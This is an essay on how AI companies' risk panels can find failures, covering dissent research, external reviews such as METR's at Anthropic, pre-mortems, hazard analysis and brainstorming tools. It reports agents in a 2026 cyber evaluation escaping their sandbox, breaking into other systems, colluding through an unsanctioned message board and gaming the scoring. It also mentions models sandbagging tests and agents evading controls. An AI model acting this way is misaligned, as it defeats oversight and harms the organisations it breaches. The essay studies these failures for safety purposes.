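| Everyone had read all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row supports Nemeth. Groups whose members held different wrong opinions found the right answer more often than groups that shared a single wrong opinion. If wrong dissent had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. Nearly three-quarters of the groups with differing opinions still chose a wrong answer. A dissenter who was right helped much more than one who was wrong, despite having no more information than the others and being unable to prove the case alone.

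About 43 per cent of groups got the answer right whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

Disagreement helped mainly by making people talk for longer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, members named their favourite, saw that they matched and made the decision without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups that disagreed were also somewhat less likely to repeat facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker. As a result, they said more about candidate C, even when nobody in the group had initially favoured C.

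The experiment has two limits that matter for AI panels. The researchers couldn't assign people to favour C, so the students who saw C's merits early may have been more capable than the rest, which would exaggerate the benefit of having a dissenter who is right. They also told every group that one candidate was clearly the best on the combined facts, but a panel discussing an unprecedented failure can't assume that its members together have enough information to find the answer.

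### Assigned challenge is still better than none

Schweiger's experiments, Schwenk's pooled results and Waddell's hidden-profile study all favoured groups with an assigned challenger over groups with none. Nemeth's main comparison was between an assigned challenger and a real dissenter, which resolves most of the apparent contradiction with her findings. An assigned challenger could easily be better than no challenger and worse than a real dissenter, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt found this order for what groups choose to read. Nemeth describes no group without a dissenter in her management experiment, so it can't show whether an assigned challenger is better than none.

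The two groups of researchers also measured different things. In the management studies, real groups argued over a plan and judges usually scored the result. In Nemeth's experiments, people read scripted comments on a screen, and the researchers counted what each person wrote afterwards. Using one script for every dissenter isolates the effect of sincerity well, but it removes what each kind of challenger might contribute in a real meeting. An advocate with a day to prepare may find faults nobody had noticed, and a real dissenter may know something the others don't.

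It is also unclear how much of the assigned challenger's success comes from disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the benefit could come from the structure the technique gives the discussion. A group that has to write down its assumptions and go through them one by one might improve without an opponent.

Nemeth approves of one procedure that looks a lot like devil's advocacy. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that after the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and the writer has to answer questions about it. Nemeth says this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without an actual dissenter. She seems to object most to casual devil's advocacy, in which someone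 chats about the other side for ten minutes.

A group may be able to use both real dissent and a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Three-person groups made repeated decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency weakened in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and who also used a devil's advocate. This fits a little awkwardly with Nemeth's experiment, because an assigned role seems to have helped real disagreement here but spoiled it there. It may matter that the role went to one member of a group that already disagreed, rather than to the only dissenter.

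Real dissent is hard to arrange because nobody can order it. Kerschreiter and colleagues point out that decision-making groups are often like-minded, because organisations choose similar people and members grow more alike over time. Mixing people of different backgrounds may not be enough. Nemeth's example is the US cabinet, where presidents appoint people of both sexes and several ethnic groups but choose them for loyalty and similar politics.

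An AI company could do what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did and ask possible panel members for their private opinions before it forms the panel. If all the candidates think the model is safe to release, the company should look for someone who doesn't. That person will still face disapproval for speaking up, so the panel also needs rules that make criticism normal.

### Inviting everyone to criticise

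The simplest such rule is a one-sentence instruction. Traditional brainstorming rules forbid criticism, on the theory that people hold back ideas when they fear being judged. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the opposite advice in Berkeley and Paris, in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. Groups of five had 20 minutes to find ways to reduce local traffic congestion, with one member writing down what the other four said. The researchers told every group to produce as many good solutions as it could, and gave some groups no further instructions. They told the rest that freewheeling was also welcome, then either warned them not to criticise each other's ideas or advised them to debate and even criticise them.

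Among 52 groups of American women and 39 French groups made up mostly of women, the groups told to debate came up with significantly more ideas than those given no extra instructions in both countries. Groups given the traditional rule against criticism fell in between, and their number of ideas didn't differ reliably from either of the other conditions in either country.

After the discussion, members wrote down more ideas on their own, and Nemeth and colleagues added these to each person's share of the group's ideas. On this total, groups told to debate did modestly better than groups told not to criticise across both countries combined, but the difference was not significant in either country alone. So there is fairly good evidence that criticism does not reduce the number of ideas, but weaker evidence that it produces more ideas than the traditional rule against it. The researchers counted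 the ideas and did not test whether they would reduce traffic.

Nemeth and colleagues think people may worry less about being judged when criticism is officially part of the job, but they prefer the explanation that competing ideas make people think harder. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either one would justify telling members of a panel to criticize each other's ideas when they list failure paths, and the instruction adds no burden.

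*Quality of decision making and group norms* (Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, 2001) compared groups that had a norm of critical thought with groups that had a norm of reaching consensus, using a modified version of Stasser and Titus's task. In both of its studies, only the critical norm improved decisions. This seemed to be because consensus groups put more value on facts that everybody already knew.

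This may explain why several apparently sensible rules, such as warning members that their information differs, failed to reduce shared-information bias. Knowing that a colleague has other facts doesn't help much if the group admires agreement. A chair who thanks people for "getting us all on the same page" may undermine the written instructions.

### Outside reviewers of AI risk reports

The Catholic Church abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. According to Nemeth, the Church listened and decided his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens was a real dissenter from outside the Church, with a right to be heard but no say in the result. Some AI companies now have a similar arrangement.

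The best example so far concerns Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell that the estimate was so close to two.

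In November METR said that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A devil's advocate would have had to attack the report on both points. Because METR was free to accept the whole report and did agree on the first point, its disagreement on the second is more informative.

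METR had also disagreed in May, when it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

METR has some clear advantages over a challenger on the company's own panel. Its staff don't need a promotion from Anthropic, and it took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its criticism reaches the public, so executives can't suppress it by ignoring it in a meeting. But outside reviewers often arrive after the company has written its analysis, when changing it is more embarrassing, while an internal challenger can object before colleagues have made up their minds. No experiment has tested whether an outside review can make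 a company's staff reconsider, as a dissenter in the room can.

#### What the companies allow

A reviewer's dissent depends on what they can see and what they can publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up the power to veto their reports, though it kept the power to require narrow redactions. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

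| Arrangement | What the reviewers see | What the company can do to a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review, on Anthropic's older terms | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, on the new terms | Much of what an employee sees | Require redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What an agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

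The October review in the first row shows that a company's formal power over a review can reveal little about the review itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have blocked their work but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. They also call the review relatively lightweight, because they had only the report to work from.

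METR had much better access but published far less of what it knew. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it isn't directly comparable with the one in the August report, which compares research with and without AI.

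#### What redaction and delay do to dissent

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason, including on safety grounds, because a detailed account of how to make AI research faster would help companies with weaker safeguards. But evidence of how fast a company is moving would also show whether its risk report is too reassuring, and the company deciding what to cut benefits from some of the cuts.

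Redaction leaves outsiders with METR's conclusion and few of its reasons. METR is like a group member in the hidden-profile experiments who holds crucial facts but is allowed to tell the group only which candidate they prefer. That is better than silence, but the pilot experiment suggests that disagreement works largely by bringing facts into the discussion. Other experts can't check METR's reasoning for mistakes or combine its evidence with their own. They can only decide how much to trust METR, a kind of deference to authority that discussion rules try to prevent. Checking would be worthwhile here because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

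Some readers drew strong conclusions anyway. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had moved many people towards expecting faster progress. He said a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, possibly less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong, but outsiders have little to test them with.

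METR's right to say what is missing limits the damage redactions can do. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the right to disclose what was missing, a heavily redacted review would look like a complete one based on little evidence, and readers would blame the reviewer.

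Delay does a different kind of harm, because a review can't affect a decision the company has already made. METR's November view on the July models came almost four months after the date it was assessing. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they improve as much during a three-month delay as they used to in six months. Delay was not a problem at Anthropic, where METR published its assessment only a week after its staff finished their work. OpenAI's power to request a delay could matter more if an assessor objects shortly before a launch.

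Neither restriction has to apply inside the company, since its own staff may read the evidence that outsiders can't. A company could give its risk panel the full review before a release decision and require a written answer to each disagreement. METR (2026) offers a partial example. In March it reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

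## The case for assuming that the failure has happened

Sincere dissenters are hard to find, and outside reviewers often arrive late. The American psychologist Gary Klein designed the pre-mortem to draw out everyone's doubts at the start. In a pre-mortem, a group assumes that its plan has failed. The method relies on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it had already happened.

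### Klein's argument

According to *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), many projects fail because people are reluctant to mention their doubts during planning. If the leader asks what might go wrong, the easiest answer is "not much", and anyone who says more seems to be against the plan. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the group to assume that the plan has failed, and the task is to explain why. Everyone does this at once, so nobody stands out the way a lone devil's advocate does.

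The exercise takes five steps:

1. The leader briefs the group on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the group went ahead and the plan failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, members work alone and write down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. The project manager reads out one reason. Each of the others then reads out a different one, and they keep going until they have recorded every reason.
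5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

When members write down their reasons by themselves, the first opinion voiced can't influence what they write. Reading out a different reason each time should reduce shared-information bias, because a member can't use a turn to repeat what a colleague has just said.

Klein describes a session about software for military planners in which a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops planners used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. At another company, an executive explained that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. It is hard to imagine anyone volunteering that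 in an ordinary planning meeting.

These are the inventor's own success stories, and he doesn't describe any unproductive sessions. He also thinks the exercise weakens people's attachment to a plan they have invested in, makes them feel valued for spotting problems, and helps them notice early signs of trouble later on.

The last step looks like the weakest, since the project manager may be the person with the most to lose from changing the plan. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommended pre-mortems for US national security strategy, change this step by having the participants themselves judge which failures are at all likely and suggest changes. McDermott (2023) describes a later version that ends with what each person can do to prevent the failure. She first met the exercise as a new graduate at Klein's company and remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful, so the exercise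 doesn't remove the fear of being judged and may just reward a different kind of remark.

A pre-mortem may bring out authentic dissent, because members can give reasons they believe. But someone who thinks the plan is fine has to make reasons up, and colleagues can't always tell which reasons are sincere. In Nemeth's experiments, people discounted an assigned objection even when they knew the speaker believed it, but the experiments did not test groups in which everyone had the same assignment.

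Klein designed the exercise for projects, which have a plan, an owner and a deadline. A threat model has none of these, so a panel has to attach the exercise to something the company plans to do, such as releasing a model or running a test. The leader also has to decide how specifically to describe the failure. "The release went badly" leaves members free to think of different harms, so it should produce more threat models. "A criminal used our model to shut down a hospital" should produce more failure paths within one threat model, but somebody must already have thought of that harm. A panel could do both, starting with the vaguer version.

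### A pre-mortem on the July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions on their own, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and out of the company's other systems. It had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

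*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents had spent days working together to trick the scoring system. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agents had not gone rogue: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." If he is right, people could have foreseen the incident by imagining a very persistent machine with a test to pass, without imagining a malicious one.

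Suppose that a panel had met in June. Its chair would have described the plan, including the sandbox and the missing safeguards, and then said: "It is September. We ran the evaluation in July and it was a disaster. You have five minutes to write down what happened." The chair would not have mentioned an attack on another company, because the panel was supposed to think of that. The members might have written these reasons:

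| Member | Reason for the failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | The sandboxes all relied on one internal service, and it had a flaw we didn't know about | Add a second barrier that still works if that service fails |
| Test designer | The agents found it easier to attack the scoring than to solve the problems | Check how agents reached their answers, and stop a run when they go outside the task |
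| Engineer on the spring tests | Agents had already found a way to message each other in May, and we carried on | Find out how they did it before the next run |
| Monitoring lead | We turned off the safeguards that would have warned us | Keep the alarms on, even if the model is free to act |

Some of these changes would have been easy to make. OpenAI concluded afterwards that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

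The example illustrates the procedure and provides no evidence that it works. A good list is easy to write in December, when anyone can read what went wrong. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, explain that people who know an outcome tend to recall the facts that fit it, and then think it was likely all along because it is easy to understand. A real panel in June would also have listed dozens of reasons that had nothing to do with what followed. Someone might have worried that a contractor would leak the test questions, or that the models would recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Nobody can say whether the panel would have spent its time on the four that mattered.

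The panel may not have needed much imagination, either. OpenAI says that agents used the internal service to communicate in unexpected ways in May, and that agents compromised it in early July and caused an outage. An employee who knew about the May messages had the most useful fact on the list, and a pre-mortem would mainly have given that person an occasion to mention it.

### Where the 30 per cent figure comes from

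Advocates of the pre-mortem often say it improves foresight by 30 per cent. Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He attributed this to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

In *The premortem*, the economist Collins compares the claim that imagining an event has happened helps people identify reasons for it correctly with the study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened listed about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their study could not show whether the reasons were correct. If someone who would have listed ten reasons listed thirteen, the researchers would have counted the extra three the same way whether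 they were the best on the list or nonsense.

The claim changed further as it spread. A management textbook from Saylor Academy cites the same study as showing that simply imagining what could go wrong with a decision makes a person 30 per cent better at identifying reasons for success or failure. This version leaves out the certainty that the outcome has happened, and so describes the ordinary question that Klein wanted to replace.

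The study is still useful, because Mitchell, Russo and Pennington separated two things that a pre-mortem combines. One is certainty about the outcome, and the other is its place in time. Applied to a test of an AI system, their comparison would look like this:

| | Outcome uncertain | Outcome certain |
|---|---|---|
| Future | The test may fail next month. Why might it? | The test will fail next month. Why will it? |
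| Past | The test ended last month and we haven't heard the result. If it failed, why? | The test failed last month. Why did it? |

The extra reasons came from certainty about the outcome. Setting an event in the past did little by itself while its outcome stayed open. One plausible explanation is that people who are unsure whether something will happen spend some of their effort on that question, while people who know that it happened can spend all of it on why. A panel therefore doesn't need to put much effort into imagining itself in the future. A chair who dislikes pretending that "It is September" could say, "Take it as given that this will fail", and should get much the same benefit. Saying "Imagine we are looking back, and it may have failed" would probably lose the benefit, because it leaves the outcome open.

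### What a pre-mortem does to confidence

Most later experiments have measured how confident people are in a plan. In the best known, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, while others used methods such as listing the plan's pros and cons or only its cons. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most among those who had done the pre-mortem.

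Veinott and her colleagues thought that certainty that the plan had failed and the focus on reasons for failure both lowered confidence. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott compared a certain failure with a certain success. They gave 53 students a short plan in which a university responds to a possible security breach by telling everyone to change their password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from those who did the unrelated task, and their confidence fell. Certainty may help people think of more reasons, but imagining failure seems to be what makes them doubt the plan.

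In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, but they found no significant difference in confidence or in how well people felt they understood the plan. The sample was too small to show that the two versions are equally good. Groups also had little to add because everyone had read the same short email, whereas Klein's laptop story depends on one person knowing something the others didn't.

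Keysor and colleagues concluded that their small change in procedure had led to better idea generation, but they reported only ratings of confidence and understanding. The students also wrote down reasons and solutions, and analyzing those would have tested the claim much better.

Larger studies found a side effect. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, worked with four sets of people:

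- 937 people predicting results in the basketball play-offs
- 708 people predicting results in fantasy football
- 615 people setting themselves health goals
- 85 people solving anagrams, in a pilot study

Some participants did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, the others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without knowing if it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it tended to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

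Blaming luck is fairly reasonable for a basketball fan, who can't influence the play-offs, but less so for someone who has set a health goal. The participants were also individuals thinking about their own performance, not teams examining a shared plan. Still, a company's panel could easily fill its list with hostile governments, reckless competitors and bad luck, and never mention the company's own decision to skip a test. The chair could guard against this by asking every member for at least one reason that begins with a choice the company made.

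#### Lower confidence and better analysis

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Suppose a panel gives a sandbox a 95 per cent chance of holding, then drops to 80 per cent after a pre-mortem. The panel has moved closer to the truth if such sandboxes hold 70 per cent of the time, but further away if they hold 99 per cent of the time. The experiments with the flu plan and the passwords don't show which case applies, because nobody carried out the plans. Advocates do have a reason to welcome the drop, since people are usually overconfident about plans, but that reason doesn't come from the experiments.

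Confidence can also depend on how easily thoughts come to mind, as well as on what they are about. *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) reports this effect in students who listed either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. Three ways to fail come to mind easily, which makes failure seem likely. Twelve are hard to find, and people can take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. Thinking of many ways to fail can therefore leave someone as confident as thinking of a few ways to succeed.

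This complicates Klein's third step, in which people write down every reason they can think of. A member who runs out after six reasons may feel reassured, although the cause could be tiredness or a lack of knowledge about security. The flu experiment raises a similar worry, because students regained confidence after suggesting solutions that nobody had tried. A risk panel that ends its meeting with a list of fixes should probably record how many are in place before its members take confidence from the list.

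### Are the reasons any better?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) ran the most informative test of quality. As Collins describes it, they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find the risks and recommend changes in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used.

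The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case in which the planners had missed some serious, hard-to-predict risks, and the pre-mortem teams were more successful at finding these. This is the closest equivalent to a hidden-profile experiment for pre-mortems, because the real case provided an answer that didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

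The result calls for caution because it comes from a single case with around ten teams for each technique, and because the comparison was with group brainstorming, which does worse than working alone. If the pre-mortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote their reasons separately first, and that, rather than assuming a failure, could explain some of the gain. A panel that already makes its members write alone should expect a smaller improvement.

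Practitioners are enthusiastic about pre-mortems. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems done over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the technique was much better at drawing out risks, but the reviewers belonged to the same professional community as the people using it.

A pre-mortem can give a group a better list of risks without leading to a better plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that did a pre-mortem early in a year-long project to build a video game. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet surprisingly few teams then made their game simpler. The study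 had no comparison group, so the teams might have been even more ambitious without the exercise. But they apparently found it harder to cut something they were attached to than to admit that it might make the project fail. An AI company that has announced a launch date would have the same difficulty.

### Systematic hazard analysis

A pre-mortem depends on what the members happen to know and worry about. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have methods that require them to examine each part of a system, even if nobody is worried about it. In June 2026, a month before the OpenAI incident, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues tried three of these methods on an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*).

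They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop AI's changes to a company's code, infrastructure, tests or releases in time to prevent serious harm. They put together a description of the company from public documents and assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, including sandboxes, monitoring and human review. They didn't use better-known techniques such as fault trees, in which engineers trace an accident back to the parts that broke, because people can lose control of a system even when every part works.

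**STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is for systems that exist mainly on paper. Analysts read the documents that describe how an organisation plans to govern itself, and look for who controls what, what feedback the controllers get, and how they coordinate. Anything missing counts as a finding. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The companies' published frameworks described the authority to pause or restrict a system without naming who holds it. They named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could reduce it. These gaps are in public documents, and companies may have filled them internally.

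**STPA** (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from a diagram of who controls whom. Here an oversight team and the company's software engineers control the agent, and the agent changes the code. Analysts go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. For example, the oversight team might shut the agent down too late, after it has already done damage. This could happen without anything breaking. The alarm might reach the team slowly, or the team might see the problem at once but need approval to act.

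**FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is for systems in which everything works as designed. Analysts ask how ordinary variation in each activity could add up to a bad outcome. They found four patterns:

- Staff loosen several controls a little at a time, for the same reasons, until a problem that one control would once have caught gets past all of them.
- The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
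- The agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard against which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before they read its code, and end up checking that the code matches the explanation.

The last of these is a form of anchoring, with the agent's account of its own work as the anchor.

#### How it compares with a pre-mortem

A pre-mortem panel could have thought of any of these, but it would have been unlikely to suggest that the project failed because the company had named someone to expand its use and nobody to reduce it. Few people notice an absence like that without a procedure that makes them look for it. Hazard analysis also leaves a record that others can check, because the analysts have to write down the structure they assumed.

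FRAM calls for observing how people work, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents about how companies say they operate, and they could not confirm that any of their patterns occurs in practice. Engineers could tell them, for example, that one alarm goes off forty times a day and everybody ignores it. A pre-mortem is a quick way to collect such facts, which an analyst could then add to the diagram.

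The two approaches share some weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They also used AI models to suggest some of the possibilities, which could have skewed what they considered. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An AI agent that deliberately works around the controls breaks this assumption, and in July agents spent days trying to fool the scoring system.

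There is only weak evidence that the analysis predicted the July incident. One of its hazards, that safeguards don't match what the model can do, fits the incident very well but would fit nearly any other. Its scenario also concerned an agent writing company code, not a cyberattack test. Hindsight can't have shaped the analysis, though, because it dates from before the incident.

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no probabilities and did not rank the hazards. They argue that no catastrophic loss of control has happened, that nobody has an established way to break one down into steps with measurable chances, and that tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature, so any numbers from the public record would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to companies, which have the incident histories. This is reasonable for outsiders, but a company with a budget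 for ten fixes still has to choose among fifty gaps. Klein's manager likewise has to choose which of a pile of handwritten reasons to act on.

### Brainstorming with simulated stakeholders

A panel can also go beyond its members' own ideas by starting from a list of risks made by someone else. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a tool that writes such a list by simulating people with a stake in an AI system. It starts with a few obvious roles, such as developers, users and regulators. An AI model plays each role and suggests other people the system affects, and the tool repeats this until no new roles appear. The simulated people then propose risks over several rounds, and each sees proposals from only some of the others.

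The result depends on which roles are in contact with each other. The best arrangement was a "small-world" network, with tight clusters of related roles and a few links between clusters. A hierarchy modelled on corporate reporting lines produced risks that were less novel, perhaps because the simulated middle managers toned down unusual ideas before they reached the top. The tool favours proposals from roles that link groups with little other contact, in order to pick out novel risks. In a test on AI companion chatbots, one such role was a parent, who connected family life with the people running the technology.

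Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the list helps real people. They recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and put them into 11 teams. Five teams read risks that AI practitioners had thought of in earlier workshops. Six read the same number of risks from the tool. All the teams then did an exercise called the Futures Wheel, in which people start from a development, here the companion chatbot, and repeatedly ask what would happen next. The table gives the average number of risks per team:

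| Stage of the chain | Teams with practitioners' risks | Teams with the tool's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second step | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third step | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

All of the gain was in indirect harms. The teams with the tool's list also found an average of 3.5 risks involving failures and limitations of the AI system, while the other teams found none. They found slightly fewer privacy and security risks, 1.0 compared with 1.5.

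Panels are likely to need help finding indirect harms, because people tracing a failure path tend to stop after one step. But Zhou and colleagues counted and sorted the teams' risks without rating them, and a longer list isn't necessarily a better one. There were only five or six teams on each side, so one or two talkative teams could have produced much of the difference. Every team also had a list to start from, so the experiment can't show whether starting with a list is better than starting with a blank page.

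A more basic problem is that risks no practitioner had thought of could not count towards the tool's novelty score. Zhou and colleagues rated the tool's output by matching it to 244 risks from the practitioners' workshops and using the 108 that had a match. The parent's contribution, that people could come to rely on the chatbot too much, got the top score for novelty even though researchers had already written about it. This test leaves out the most interesting cases for a panel looking for failures that nobody has seen.

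The benefit may also shrink as the subject becomes more specialised. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, some with help from AI and some without. The help improved the quality of the assessments for a companion chatbot, but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. Participants used the AI less when coming up with ideas than when organising them and deciding what to do, and they preferred to ask for help themselves. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints in the early stage, when people are stuck. Threat models for advanced AI seem closer to the kidney case, since a good one often depends on technical detail about a particular system.

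A small workplace experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026) had three software teams build the same website. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning for the first team, the second planned without AI, and the third reviewed a plan and a list of risks that the AI had drafted. The researchers compared each team's list of risks with the problems that arose during the build. The AI alone had anticipated 36 per cent of the problems, the people alone 79 per cent, and the two together 87 per cent. The AI alone missed every problem specific to the client's setup.

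Only one team used each approach, so the differences could be due to who was on each team, and stronger models have since appeared. Caraeni and colleagues also designed the combined approach after seeing how the other two had done, which gave it an advantage. But a risk panel could easily copy one of its rules, which required the team to go through the AI's list and write down risks the AI had missed. In doing so, the team found leftover code in the client's existing website that would have taken several hours to fix, a risk that neither of the other teams had recorded.

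## The case for testing rival explanations against the evidence

A pre-mortem gives a group a list of possible causes but no good way to choose among them. Groups face the same difficulty after a failure or a puzzling test result, because several explanations usually fit what people saw. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for choosing among them. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, designed it for intelligence analysts, and both the American and British governments include it in their handbooks. Experiments have mostly found that it doesn't make people more accurate, although one part of it seems to help.

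### Heuer's argument

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer (1999) writes that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, so they stop without noticing that most of it would support other answers too. Few people can compare five explanations with every piece of evidence in their heads, so Heuer has analysts write the comparison in a table, with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.

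The method has eight steps:

1. People with different backgrounds list the possible explanations, however remote, and don't judge any of them until the list is complete.
2. They list the evidence and arguments for and against each explanation. This includes their own assumptions, and anything they would expect to see but don't.
3. They draw up the table. Taking one item of evidence at a time, they mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
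4. They reword, add or merge explanations, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. They take one explanation at a time and try to disprove it. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. They pick out the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would change if those items were wrong or misleading.
7. They report how likely all the explanations are, including the ones they don't favour.
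8. They name future events that would suggest they are wrong.

Heuer thinks the third step matters most because it shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than another. His example is a fever, which helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but is little help in working out which illness it is.

In the fifth step, the panel counts the evidence against each explanation, because supporting evidence is easy to find and may fit rival explanations equally well. Suppose a model fails fifty tasks on a test of hacking skill. Those failures fit the explanation that it lacks the skill, but a model that was holding back would have failed the same fifty. If the model then solves one of the hardest tasks when the testers disguise the task as a customer's request, that result counts heavily against lack of skill.

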